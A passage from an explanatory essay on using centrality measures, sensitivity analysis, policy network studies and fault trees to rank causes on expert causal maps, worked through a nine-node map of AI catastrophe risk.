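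NetworkX also requires every weight to be above zero, so the analyst has to drop the minus signs. Its documentation warns that the results may be wrong if the lengths are not whole numbers. The software splits the credit between two routes only if their lengths are exactly equal, but computers store most decimals approximately. On most computers, a route with steps of 0.1 and 0.2 would not tie with a single step of 0.3.

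The workaround in the NetworkX documentation is to multiply the lengths by a number such as 100 and convert them to integers. This can create a new error when the lengths are reciprocals of the strengths. Three arrows, each with a strength of 0.3, have a total length of 10, the same as one arrow with a strength of 0.1, but after the conversion the totals are 999 and 1,000. In the nine-node example, multiplying by 6 avoids this error because it makes every reciprocal a whole number.

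### Which scores jump when a weight changes slightly?

Segarra and Ribeiro call a measure stable if a node's score can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the weights:

|new score − old score| ≤ K × (sum of the changes in all the weights)

The multiple K can depend on the original network but not on the change. For degree, K is 1. For closeness, measured here as a node's total distance to all the others, K is the number of nodes. For eigenvector centrality, K is 4 divided by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues.

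No such multiple exists for betweenness. In their counterexample, two routes of equal length connect three nodes on one side of a network with three on the other. The middle node on each route gets half a point for each of the 18 ordered pairs, a total of 9. If one route becomes longer by any amount, its middle node's score drops to 0. This is the discontinuity mentioned in the previous section.

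The nine-node example has such a tie if the analyst uses logarithms. Raising the strength of the arrow from open publication to hostile hands by 1% breaks the tie, which lowers the betweenness of undetected flaws from 3.5 to 3 and raises that of hostile hands from 1.5 to 2. Total effects on an acyclic map are sums of products of weights, so they never jump like this. Exact ties are more likely on expert maps than on measured networks, since a scale with three or five levels gives many arrows the same weight.

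Segarra and Ribeiro changed every weight in random networks by up to 1% and recalculated the rankings. In networks of 100 nodes, the largest move by any node averaged 5.9 places for betweenness, compared with 1.8 for degree, 2.0 for eigenvector centrality and 2.6 for closeness. The top five stayed the same in about 60% of networks for betweenness and 75% to 95% for the other measures. One node in a network of 150 moved 19 places on betweenness, while no node moved more than eight on any other measure.

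A 1% error is tiny for an expert judgement, so these results are a strong warning about weighted betweenness but weaker reassurance about the other measures. The guarantee for eigenvector centrality applies only to connected networks with undirected links, and it is weak when the two largest eigenvalues are close together, as in Sharkey's joined networks, where a slight difference in density moved most of the score to one half of the network.

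Segarra and Ribeiro's stable version of betweenness scores a node by the total increase in the lengths of the shortest paths between the other nodes when it is deleted. This works well if there is always another path, but most causal maps are too sparse for that. In the nine-node example, deleting any of the five intermediate nodes leaves some pair of nodes with no path between them, so all five get an infinite score.

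### How errors grow along a path

The effect of a path is the product of its weights, so errors in the weights multiply too. If every weight is off by the same factor k, the effect of a path with three arrows is off by k³. This could easily happen, because a group may use "strong" generously throughout or an analyst may choose a scale that inflates every answer. The table shows the size of each total effect if all the true weights are 50% weaker or 50% stronger than the experts think.

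| Node | Estimate | All weights 50% weaker | All weights 50% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, undetected flaws | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| E, emergency response | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| T, safety testing | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| H, capability in hostile hands | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| R, competitive pressure | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| S, security | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| G, government coordination | 0.048 | 0.003 | 0.243 |
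| O, open publication | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Competitive pressure ranges from 0.02 to 0.54 and emergency response from 0.15 to 0.45, so the experts' estimates don't settle which matters more. Competitive pressure overtakes hostile hands if all the weights are 12% stronger than estimated, testing if they are 25% stronger, and emergency response if they are 37% stronger. Stronger weights generally raise nodes far upstream relative to nodes close to the outcome. People could therefore disagree about whether to act on root causes or on the last line of defence just because some of them give higher ratings than others.

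Independent errors partly cancel along a path because some weights are too high and others too low. If each weight has a typical error of 10%, the effect of a three-arrow path has a typical error of about 17% (√3 × 10%), compared with 33% if all three weights were 10% too high.

If each weight in the nine-node example can independently take any value within 50% of its estimate, with all values equally likely, the score for competitive pressure has a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 0.07. The score could still reach 0.02 or 0.54, but only if all six weights on its two paths were at their lower limits or all six were at their upper limits.

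Independent errors can also change parts of the ranking that a shared error does not. Undetected flaws and emergency response are both one arrow from the catastrophe, so a shared error never changes their order, but independent errors reverse it about 26% of the time. Under a shared error, the effect of open publication stays at exactly zero because its two paths cancel. With independent errors they no longer cancel, and the effect is typically about 0.07 in size and equally likely to be harmful or helpful.

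### When experts disagree about the sign

Averaging experts' weights preserves an arrow's sign if they disagree only about its strength, but can remove the arrow if they disagree about the sign. If one expert gives it +0.5 and another −0.5, the average is zero, which in a fuzzy cognitive map means there is no causal link, although both experts believe there is one.

Averaging can still be useful when only one arrow is disputed. Suppose a second group of experts thinks that open publication increases undetected flaws (+0.3) because other developers copy flawed designs. The total effect of publication is 0 on the first group's map, +0.24 on the second group's, and +0.12 on the averaged map. If the two groups are equally likely to be right, +0.12 is the correct expected effect. But the averaged map doesn't show that settling the dispute could greatly change the decision.

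Averaging the weights fails badly when the same experts disagree about two arrows on one path. Suppose one expert gives both arrows +0.5 and another gives both −0.5. Multiplying the weights along the path gives a total effect of +0.25 on each expert's map. The averaged map has zero on both arrows, so its total effect is zero, even though both experts' maps imply +0.25. The analyst can avoid this by calculating the total effects on each expert's map before averaging.

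Two experts who give an arrow opposite signs may both be right about different mechanisms, so the reason for their disagreement should be checked before their answers are averaged. If both are right, the map needs two paths instead of one disputed arrow. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) gives a formal way to merge causal models when experts disagree about the structure because they focus on different parts of a problem. The models have to meet a compatibility condition, so the method can't resolve every dispute.

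If the experts really contradict each other, the analyst can keep their maps separate and give each a probability. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), an expert may propose several maps, and each map's probability is the chance that the expert is right multiplied by the expert's confidence in that map. If an expert has a 60% chance of being right and splits their confidence 70/30 between two maps, the maps get probabilities of 42% and 18%. *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps and Neutrosophic Cognitive Maps* suggests the simpler option of allowing indeterminate arrows. This distinguishes "we don't know" from "no effect", but it doesn't produce a ranking.

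Adigun and colleagues instead change how much each expert counts. For each question, their method compares the prediction from each expert's map with the prediction from the combined map, and gives more weight to the experts whose predictions differ most. In a test with seven artificial experts, one began with half the total weight and ended with between 8% and 13%, depending on the question. This keeps an unusual view from being averaged away, but it gives dissenters more weight whether or not they know more. Adigun and colleagues gave all the experts equal credibility in the test and note that different credibility weights could dampen or strengthen the effect. The method also doesn't help with a simple contradiction, because two experts who differ equally from the combined map get equal weight and their opposing arrows still cancel.

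### How often does each node come first?

A sensitivity analysis can show which parts of a ranking survive all this uncertainty. The analyst repeatedly draws a plausible set of weights, recalculates the ranking and counts how often each node is near the top:

1. Ask each expert for the lowest and highest plausible strength of every arrow. If the experts gave confidence ratings instead, use wider ranges where confidence is low.
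2. Pick one expert's map at random, so that contradictory signs never get mixed, and draw a weight for each arrow from that expert's range. To allow for shared errors, also multiply all the weights by a common random factor.
3. Calculate every node's total effect on the outcome and rank the nodes.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report how often each node comes first and how often it is in the top three or five.

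More draws make the estimates more precise. If a node's true frequency is 25%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 draws and less than 1 point with 10,000. The exercise is also worth repeating with a different coding of the verbal scale.

The method has precedents outside causal mapping. *Accounting for uncertainty and disagreement* describes a choice between five ways of treating farmland contaminated with radioactive caesium. The analysts replaced verbal scores with ranges, then drew values from those ranges to produce 10,000 rankings. *Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* applies a similar idea to causal loop diagrams.

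If experts can give only a range for a weight, there is no reason to treat every value in it as equally likely. *Dynamics of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with Uncertain Weights* (2024) discusses models that use the range alone. With such a model, an analyst could report the highest and lowest rank each node can reach. This is more cautious than assuming equal likelihood, but it often leaves many nodes tied.

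We can work out the first-place frequencies for the nine-node example without a simulation. For the table, we assume independent errors of up to 50% in each weight, and for betweenness we set each arrow's length to 1 ÷ its strength.

| Node | Has the largest total effect | Has the highest betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| F, undetected flaws | 72% | 0% |
| E, emergency response | 25% | 0% |
| H, capability in hostile hands | 2% | 0% |
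| R, competitive pressure | almost 0% | 100% |
| T, S, G and O | 0% | 0% |

Competitive pressure has the highest betweenness whatever the weights, because every path from government coordination to the rest of the map goes through it. Someone who tested only the betweenness ranking would conclude that the top result is perfectly robust, even though competitive pressure almost never has the largest effect on the catastrophe. The sensitivity analysis therefore has to rank nodes by what the decision maker cares about.

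### Choosing an intervention under uncertainty

*Robust Intervention in Networks* (Jeong, Lim and Shin, 2025) studies how to choose an intervention when its effects are uncertain. A planner distributes resources among people or institutions that influence each other. The planner knows the average strength of each influence and how much it varies, but not whether the errors tend to go together. To be safe, the planner assumes that the errors combine in the most damaging way. When the planner adds resources everywhere, the worst case is that the errors in all the influences on each recipient point in the same direction, much like the shared errors above.

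Their simplest example has two recipients. The first has an average influence of m, which is greater than 1, and a standard deviation of v. Both numbers are 1 for the second. The cost of intervening rises with the square of the amount, at a rate c. The planner should give the first recipient at least as much as the second only if

v ≤ ½ [ (m − 1) + √( 2c(m − 1) + (m + 1)² ) ]

If m is 2 and c is 8, the threshold is 3. The more influential recipient should then get twice as much as the other when v is 2, the same amount when v is 3, and half as much when v is 4. Jeong and colleagues conclude that targeting highly central agents, the usual recommendation in models with a known network, may not be the best plan once the planner takes uncertainty into account.

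This result depends on what the planner wants. The model penalises any distance from a target, so doing better than planned is as bad as doing worse by the same amount. But someone trying to prevent a catastrophe would welcome a larger reduction in risk than expected. If they care only about average risk and the effects are linear, they should compare average total effects per unit of cost and ignore how much those effects vary.

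Even then, uncertainty about the weights can change the average effects. If the weights have independent errors of up to 50%, the average effect of competitive pressure stays at 0.16. If all the weights are off by the same factor, and every factor from 0.5 to 1.5 is equally likely, the average rises to 0.20. This is because the effect is a product of three weights, which rises more when they are all scaled up than it falls when they are all scaled down by the same percentage. The average effect of emergency response stays at 0.3 in both cases.

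## What is centrality used for in policy network analysis, and does that use carry over?

Political scientists use centrality to study who has influence over a policy. In policy network analysis, the nodes are organisations or people, such as ministries, parties, companies and campaign groups. A tie can stand for contact, cooperation, an exchange of resources or a shared position. Researchers usually collect the ties by asking each organisation whom it works with. According to *The roles actors play in policy networks*, researchers are interested in central actors because they assume these actors control information, link opposing coalitions and directly affect decisions.

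### Prominence and brokerage

These studies use degree to measure prominence, because an organisation with many ties is visible and hears from many others. They use betweenness to measure brokerage, which means connecting groups that otherwise have little contact.

Degree and betweenness can rank the same organisation at opposite ends. Suppose four AI companies all talk to one another, and so do four campaign groups. The only link between the companies and the campaign groups is a standards body that talks to one of each. With two contacts, it has the lowest degree of the nine organisations. But it has the highest betweenness, at 16, because the shortest paths between all 16 pairs of a company and a campaign group run through it. The two organisations it talks to score 15 each, and the other six score zero.

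A high score shows only that the standards body is in a position to broker a deal. The body may have no interest in one, or the two camps may not trust it.

### Finding the brokers of a Swiss climate law

Ingold and Varone, in *Treating Policy Brokers Seriously*, looked for the brokers behind Switzerland's law on CO2 emissions. They drew on 50 interviews within 34 organisations in 2005 and 2006. Nine organisations formed a coalition that wanted a tax on CO2, 11 formed one that preferred a "climate penny" on motor fuels, and 14 belonged to neither. The government eventually combined the two measures, applying the penny to motor fuels and the tax to other fuels.

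Ingold and Varone calculated betweenness from organisations' answers about whom they had worked with closely. They also asked which organisations were the most important. The table shows some of the results for 2000 to 2008, with betweenness as a percentage of the highest possible score.

| Organisation outside both coalitions | Betweenness | Share of respondents who called it important |
|---|---|---|
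| Christian Democratic People's Party | 13.7 | 72% |
| Federal Office of Energy | 6.1 | 83% |
| State Secretariat for Economic Affairs | 1.5 | 23% |
| Energy Agency for the Economy | 1.1 | 74% |
| Environment and energy ministry | 1.0 | 72% |

They identified the first two as brokers, but betweenness alone would not have identified them. The Office of Energy's score was barely above the network's average of 6. The environmental group WWF, which belonged to the pro-tax coalition, had the highest score, 29.4. Other organisations rarely confirmed the collaborations that WWF reported, so Ingold and Varone treated its score with caution.

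Betweenness and reputation also measured different things. The study gives both figures for 12 organisations outside the coalitions, and the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.65. The ministry had almost no betweenness, yet its head announced the final decision.

The best evidence for brokerage was what the two organisations did. The Office of Energy had suggested combining the tax and the penny, even though it preferred a different solution. The minister confirmed this in a letter and called the office's presence at a decisive meeting "crucial". The Christian Democrats, who were split, supported the combination in parliament, and politicians from both sides acknowledged their role. The researchers used betweenness to help find candidate brokers, then checked them against beliefs, interviews and documents.

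This study covers one case, in Switzerland, where brokers have unusually good opportunities. Opponents of a law there can obstruct it in a parliamentary committee or threaten a referendum, which gives both sides a reason to compromise. Ingold and Varone also call for studies of cases in which brokers were active but the policy didn't change.

### Does centrality predict power, or a reputation for power?

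Researchers more often compare centrality with reputation, because nobody can directly observe how much power an organisation has. In *Unpacking reputational power*, Fischer and Sciarini (2015) examined how well reputation measures power in ten Swiss decision-making processes. The results mostly supported the measure, but people systematically attributed more power to organisations they worked with.

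That bias could make centrality look more accurate than it is. Suppose people call an organisation powerful half the time if they work with it and a quarter of the time if they don't, whatever its real power. Among 30 respondents, an organisation with 20 collaborators would get 12.5 votes on average, and one with four collaborators would get 8.5. Degree would predict reputation even though neither was related to power.

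*Network ties, institutional roles and advocacy tactics* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2021) surveyed organisations involved in climate policy in Czechia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Portugal and Sweden. It modelled which organisations named which others as influential, accounting for how ties in a network depend on one another. Network ties and institutional roles predicted which organisations were named better than tactics such as lobbying and media campaigns did. Its review of earlier research cites *Structural and Institutional Determinants of Influence Reputation* (Ingold and Leifeld, 2016), which studied five policy networks and found that betweenness, collaboration ties and committee memberships were all associated with a reputation for influence.

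These studies reasonably support using centrality to identify who seems influential. They provide less evidence about who changes a policy, and none about whether the policy works, such as whether a climate law reduces emissions.

### Networks of claims, and studies of AI policy

A discourse network links actors to the claims they make in public. Researchers go through speeches, consultation responses or newspaper articles and record who made each claim and whether they supported or opposed it. Let B be a grid with a row for each actor and a column for each claim, with a 1 wherever the actor supports the claim. Then

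shared claims = BBᵀ

where Bᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped. The entry for two actors is the number of claims they both support, which becomes the strength of the tie between them. A similar calculation for opposing positions gives a network of conflict.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) applied the method to 6,421 statements about AI in Germany. Politicians, interest groups, scientific experts and officials made these statements in parliamentary debates, government consultations and newspapers. Most of these actors treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy.

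Centrality means something different here because two actors can be linked without having met. If everyone supports more funding for AI research, an organisation that says only that will be linked to everyone. Researchers can also reverse the calculation and link claims that the same actors make (BᵀB). A central claim in that network is popular and appears alongside many others. "Competition makes AI companies cut corners on testing" could be the most central claim in a debate whether or not it is true, so its rank does not indicate the strength of the corresponding arrow on a causal map.

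Recent work on related questions in AI policy does not always rank actors. *Post-GPT Policy*, by Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, combines language processing with close reading to trace how EU policy documents and the media discussed AI risk around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes who needs to learn from whom as the law takes effect. It sorts the actors into companies along the supply chain, oversight authorities and affected stakeholders, and warns that who will take part in which exchanges is still uncertain. A centrality score based on the exchanges planned in the law could therefore differ a lot from one based on the exchanges that take place.

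*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses language models to play the parties affected by a bill. Each party decides whether the bill would benefit or harm it, then chooses whom to persuade or ally with and sends a message of up to 150 characters. The parties read the messages they receive and reconsider. An analyst could turn the messages into a network to see which parties the others most want on their side. The analyst would have to check the result against real lobbying before relying on it.

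### Ranking risks by who raised them

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, September 2026) uses the centrality of actors to rank AI risks. The study was meant to help workshops get beyond obvious concerns such as privacy. Its test case was an AI companion chatbot.

The method begins with five stakeholders: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. A language model plays each one and suggests others who affect the system or are affected by it. These suggest more in turn, and the software merges near-duplicates. The suggestions also provide the links of the network, from which the software removes weak links and loops. Each simulated stakeholder then proposes risks after reading those of the stakeholders that point to it. A risk's score is the sum of the centralities of everyone who raised it:

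score(risk) = Σ centrality(s)

where s runs over the stakeholders who raised the risk.

For comparison, 45 AI practitioners had produced 244 risks in eight workshops. Five outside experts rated risks for novelty and several other qualities, and the table shows their average ratings on a five-point scale. The quality score combines plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and how specific the risk is to this kind of chatbot. "Small-world" networks have tight clusters with a few links between them.

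| Method | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One language model, no network | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders, no network ranking | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, ranked by degree | 4.05 | 3.18 |
| Small-world network, ranked by closeness | 3.96 | 3.02 |
| Small-world network, ranked by betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Random network, ranked by betweenness | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network with only the first five stakeholders, ranked by betweenness | 3.19 | 2.36 |

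Stakeholders with high betweenness gave the most novel risks, and those with high degree gave the highest-quality ones. Zhou and colleagues think this is because well-connected stakeholders repeat widely held concerns, while those who bridge separate groups notice different risks. The simulated product manager worried that the chatbot might not work with existing infrastructure, a risk that scored 1 for novelty. The simulated parent worried that users might rely on the chatbot too much and fail to develop real relationships. That risk scored 5, although earlier research had documented similar harms.

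The choice of centrality measure mattered less than the choice of stakeholders. Switching from degree to betweenness raised novelty by 0.30 points, whereas expanding the original set of five stakeholders raised it by 1.12. With only the original five, betweenness did barely better than a single language model. The comparison also used only the 108 practitioner risks that matched something the systems had produced, so it couldn't count a risk that no practitioner had thought of, even though such a risk might have been the most novel.

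Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the network's risks helped people think of further risks. They divided 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Six teams started from the network's risks and five from the practitioners' risks, and all of them worked out possible consequences in three stages. Teams that started from the network's risks found an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the other teams. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences per team, so the whole difference came from the later stages. Teams that started from the practitioners' risks found slightly more privacy and security risks.

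This is encouraging for the tool as a whole, but it doesn't test centrality, because the two lists differed in both stakeholders and ranking method, and no team received network risks ranked another way.

Centrality could still help someone drawing a causal map decide whom to ask before they start. People who bridge different groups might know of causal routes that the mapmaker would otherwise miss. But the mapmaker couldn't tell from a risk's centrality score what causes the risk or how to reduce it.

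### Ranking causes in the same way

Public health researchers have applied the same measures directly to causes. In *Quantifying a Systems Map*, McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues (2016) analysed a causal loop diagram of childhood obesity with 114 variables and 209 arrows. A community had drawn the diagram in four workshops in 2014. A working group of 12, including people from health services and local government, developed it, and 49 members of the wider community joined the final workshop.

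The three measures picked out different variables:

- Level of physical activity had the most incoming arrows (14), followed by participation in sports (13) and junk food consumption (11).
- Advertising and sponsorship of fast and processed food had the most outgoing arrows (7), followed by schools with a healthy curriculum (6).
- "Kids with healthy weight" had the highest betweenness (805), followed by participation in sports (791), positive body image (717) and junk food consumption (638).

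Betweenness ranked healthy weight first among the possible interventions, but healthy weight is the outcome that the community wanted to improve. It can have a high score because it is part of feedback loops, unlike the catastrophe in the nine-node example. For instance, a healthy weight improves body image, which encourages sport, which helps children to keep a healthy weight.

McGlashan and colleagues suggest that variables with high betweenness could spread change from one part of the diagram to another. They also suggest the school curriculum as a promising leverage point, because it influences six other variables and the community can change it through school canteen policy. This second suggestion is more useful because it accounts for what someone could actually do. Food advertising influences even more variables, but they note that the community may be unable to change it because it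 has no incoming arrows. A national government might be able to, so food advertising could be a good target on a map drawn for a government.

The study didn't test whether changing any of these variables would affect children's weight, and its measures ignored the arrows' signs and any delays. McGlashan and colleagues were reassured that well-known causes of obesity ranked highest, but the participants probably knew about those causes too and drew more arrows around them. Simulating changes to the most central variables, which they suggested as a next step, would have been a real test. Others have since adopted the general approach, as Crielaard and colleagues' count of 29 papers shows.

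### What changes when the nodes are causes

McGlashan and colleagues describe a variable with high betweenness as "managing the flow of information" between other variables. That makes sense for a ministry or a trade association, which can receive information and decide what to do with it. Junk food consumption can do neither, so the interpretation needs a separate justification on a causal map, where at least three of its assumptions fail.

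The first assumption is that the nodes are all the same kind of thing. Any two organisations in the Swiss network could hold a meeting, and a tie meant roughly the same thing for each pair. The nodes of the nine-node example include a market condition, an activity and a disaster. The arrow from competitive pressure to testing represents a change in companies' behaviour, while the arrow from undetected flaws to the catastrophe represents a technical failure. Counting these arrows as equal ties hides most of what matters about them. The assumption doesn't fully hold for organisations either, since some can pass laws and others can't, which is one reason institutional roles help predict influence.

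Organisations also choose their contacts, so when many of them seek out the same agency, that is evidence that they find it useful or powerful. Ties can reveal motives too. The Swiss Office of Energy had just lost 40% of its main programme's budget, and it hoped that a compromise would bring it new responsibilities. In a causal map, the mapmaker chooses which arrows to draw for a factor such as competitive pressure, which can't seek partners or benefit from its position.

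Finally, information can pass through several organisations almost intact, as when a proposal goes from an agency to a minister and then to parliament, but causal influence usually weakens at each step. The average distance between variables in the obesity diagram is 4.65 arrows. If every arrow passed on half of a change, a path of four or five arrows would pass on only 3% to 6% of it. McGlashan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the average distance as a sign that the system spreads influence efficiently. Borgatti's argument that each measure assumes a particular kind of traffic applies here as well.

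A broker can also choose to forward one message and block another. Competitive pressure is a factor in a causal map, so it can't choose to let government coordination improve testing but not security. Even a node in the same position as a broker therefore lacks the discretion that makes brokers powerful.

Ingold and Varone could check their results by asking the people involved what the Office of Energy had done. The nodes in a causal map are causes, so the equivalent check is to estimate what happens when one of them changes, using experiments, historical data or a simulation.

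### Choose the intervention first, then look for the people

Actor centrality can still help once a decision maker has chosen an intervention by its estimated effect. Suppose a government uses the nine-node example and decides to require more safety testing. It then needs to know who could implement the policy and who could block it, and policy network analysis was designed to answer such questions.

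The analyst would ask companies, regulators, testing organisations and campaign groups whom they work with on testing, and whom they agree and disagree with. The analyst would also check that both sides report each tie, given what happened with WWF. An organisation with many confirmed ties to developers may be well placed to spread a testing standard. If developers and campaigners are deadlocked, someone with moderate views and ties to both may be able to negotiate a compromise.

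Finding potential blockers also requires a list of who has the formal power to say no. The Swiss ministry's betweenness of 1.0 did not reflect its authority, and a parliamentary committee can delay a bill regardless of its members' centrality scores. A company could likewise be peripheral in discussions about AI policy but own the only facilities where the tests can be run.

The analyst should collect the ties shortly before using them, because organisations can change them. If a second company in the invented network at the start of this section starts talking to a second campaign group, the standards body's betweenness falls from 16 to 3, because most messages now have a shorter route around it. Scores can also rise, as the Swiss Christian Democrats' did, from zero in the 1990s to 13.7 in the following period.

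Relying on the most central organisations also has a political drawback. Wagner and colleagues point out that influence tends to belong to established actors, which may hold back more ambitious climate policies. The same could happen in AI policy if a government consults only well-known companies and agencies. People who would be harmed might have few ties but know things the central actors don't.

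Information about the actors can change the choice of intervention, because the actors affect how far a policy could move a node and at what cost. In the nine-node example, emergency response has a larger total effect than testing, 0.3 against 0.2. If the two cost the same, but opposition would limit emergency response to half a unit while a broker could secure a full unit of testing, testing would reduce the risk by 0.2 and emergency response by only 0.15. The analyst still has to start with the causal effects, because a well-connected broker might find it easier to secure agreement on open publication than on testing or emergency response, but with the example's weights that agreement wouldn't reduce the risk at all.

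## What do centrality scores leave out, and which methods supply it?

The map omits opposition and cost, which can reverse the choice between safety testing and emergency response. Centrality scores also leave out how causes combine, whether two interventions overlap, how long effects take, and whether a policy changes an arrow instead of a node. Methods exist for each of these, but they all need information that the arrows don't contain.

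### How causes combine

Suppose nodes A and B each have one arrow, pointing to the same harm. A and B fail independently, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. Any measure that uses only the arrows gives them the same score, but their importance depends on whether the harm requires both failures or just one.

- If both must fail, the risk is 0.05. Lowering A's failure probability by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.1 points, and doing the same for B lowers it by 0.5 points. B matters five times as much.
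- If either failure is enough, the risk is 0.55. The same change lowers the risk by 0.9 points for A and 0.5 points for B, so A matters more.

These figures are the nodes' Birnbaum importance, which compares the effects of changing each node's failure probability by the same amount. If a policy would instead halve the failure probability of the node it targets, A and B are equally good targets when both must fail, and A is nine times as good when either failure is enough.

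A fault tree records this missing logic. It works down from the harm to basic events, such as a pump failing to start. At each step, an AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, trace the idea to work at Bell Telephone Labs in the early 1960s on the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

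The right gate depends on the outcome as well as the system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a pipe that runs from a source through two components to a receiver. If the problem is that nothing reaches the receiver, any one blockage is enough to cause it. If the problem is an unwanted flow, the source and both components must fail to stop it. Similarly, if two reviewers must approve an AI model's release, both have to make a mistake for a dangerous model to be released, but either one can needlessly delay a safe model.

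Andrews and Lunt analyze a system that fails if A fails, if B and C both fail, or if B and D both fail. C and D have identical positions, but C fails with probability 0.1 and D with probability 0.2, so preventing D's failures would remove 22% of the total risk, compared with 10% for C.

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the failures are independent. NASA gives the example of three backup components that each fail one time in a thousand. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, they fail together about one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Three AI monitors built on the same model could have this problem, so an analyst needs to estimate how often they would miss the same thing.

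A Bayesian network can represent cases between AND and OR, such as one failure causing harm 30% of the time and two failures causing it 90% of the time. With the failure probabilities above, the Birnbaum importance is 0.33 for A and 0.45 for B. It also requires a probability of harm for every combination of causes.

Bayesian networks can't contain loops, and NASA's handbook tells analysts to remove loops from fault trees. A race between developers is a loop, so modeling it requires a different method.

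### Interventions that duplicate or need each other

A ranking of single nodes can't show which interventions work well together. Suppose that in the nine-node example, a catastrophe happens only if the emergency response fails and either flaws go undetected or dangerous capability is in hostile hands. Suppose also that these three events are independent, with probabilities of 0.5 for a failed response, 0.3 for undetected flaws and 0.2 for hostile hands.

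| What a policy prevents | Remaining risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | – |
| Undetected flaws | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Capability in hostile hands | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Both of these | 0 | 0.22 |
| Failed emergency response | 0 | 0.22 |
| Failed emergency response and undetected flaws | 0 | 0.22 |

Preventing both flaws and hostile capability gives a larger reduction than the sum of the two separate reductions (0.19). But if the emergency response is certain to work, also removing flaws gives no further reduction.

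Minimal cut sets show this pattern without probabilities. A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the harm, and it is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. The two minimal cut sets here are flaws with a failed response and hostile capability with a failed response. The failed response is in both, so preventing it is enough. Otherwise, the decision maker has to prevent both the flaws and the hostile capability. *BFL* (2022), which presents a formal language for reasoning about fault trees, also defines the reverse idea, the minimal path set, which is a group of components, none of them redundant, that guarantees safety if they all keep working.

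*Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) points out that small cut sets show where a system is vulnerable. Andrews and Lunt's example of a tank that can overflow has seven components and nine minimal cut sets. Eight are pairs and the ninth is a single relay, so an engineer with no failure data could reasonably check the relay first.

Another major advantage of cut sets over centrality is that they don't depend on how the same logic is drawn. Andrews and Lunt note that engineers will probably draw different trees for the same failure, but that the trees will have the same minimal cut sets if their logic is the same. They show two different drawings that both reduce to {B, D} and {A, B, C}. Splitting a link into steps can change a betweenness ranking, but it doesn't change which combinations of the original failures cause the harm.

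Fault trees require the logic of each gate as an extra input, and experts may disagree about that logic. The total probability is also hard to calculate for large trees. With 100,000 minimal cut sets, the exact formula has about five billion terms for pairs of sets alone, so analysts use approximations.

In *The Key Player Problem*, Borgatti makes a similar argument about social networks. He distinguishes between removing people to break up a network and choosing people to spread something through it, and shows that centrality isn't designed for either task. In one of his networks, removing the node that scores highest on every measure he considers leaves all the others connected, while removing a different node splits the network into five pieces.

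Choosing several nodes makes the problem worse. In another example, the two nodes that are individually best to remove connect the same groups, so removing both does no more than removing one. Pairing one of them with a node that is much less effective on its own would work better. The same happens when the goal is to spread something through the network. Two nodes that each reach five others reach no more together than either does alone, but pairing one of them with a node that reaches only three covers the whole network.

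Borgatti therefore scores the whole set. For breaking up a network, he measures the share of pairs that can no longer reach each other:

fragmentation = 1 − Σ_k s_k(s_k − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of nodes and s_k is the size of each remaining piece. Ten nodes in two pieces of five give 1 − 40/90 = 0.56. A computer starts with a random set, repeatedly makes the swap that improves the score most, and stops when no swap helps. It then tries again from other random sets, because the first answer may not be the best one.

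Borgatti tested this on a network of 63 suspected terrorists. Removing three of them broke the network into seven pieces. Another set of three, which included two of the same people, could reach everyone within two links. The best set depends on the goal, even when the network stays the same.

On a causal map, the analyst should score each set by how much it lowers the risk of the catastrophe, not by fragmentation, which gives every pair of nodes equal weight. A computer can check all 4,060 sets of three that can be drawn from 30 candidate interventions. Choosing five nodes from 265 would require a search like Borgatti's, because there are about ten billion possible sets.

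Two policies that each look good can partly duplicate each other, even in the linear version of the nine-node example. Lowering competitive pressure by one unit reduces the risk by 0.16, of which 0.12 comes from more testing. If a law fixes the amount of testing regardless of competition, lowering competitive pressure reduces the risk by only 0.04, through better security.

### What the same budget can buy

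Suppose the same budget could raise testing by 0.4 units, emergency response by 0.1, or government coordination by 1.0.

| Node | Size of total effect | Achievable shift | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, safety testing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| G, government coordination | 0.048 | 1.0 | 0.048 |
| E, emergency response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Emergency response has the largest total effect, followed by testing and then coordination. When the three are ranked by the effect the money buys, testing comes first, coordination second and emergency response last. Betweenness also happens to rank testing first, but it scores the other two zero.

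The extra input is an estimate of the achievable shift, ideally a range from someone who has run similar programmes. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. For example, emergency response would be the best of the three if the budget could raise it by more than about 0.27 units, so an expert only needs to judge whether that is realistic. If nobody knows, a value-of-information calculation can show whether it is worth finding out.

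Overlap matters again when there is a second budget of the same size. If the first budget funds a law that holds testing 0.4 units higher, the effect of coordination falls from 0.048 to 0.012, because most of it ran through testing. The second budget should then go to emergency response, which still reduces the risk by 0.03, even though coordination is next in the ranking.

### Running a map with feedback

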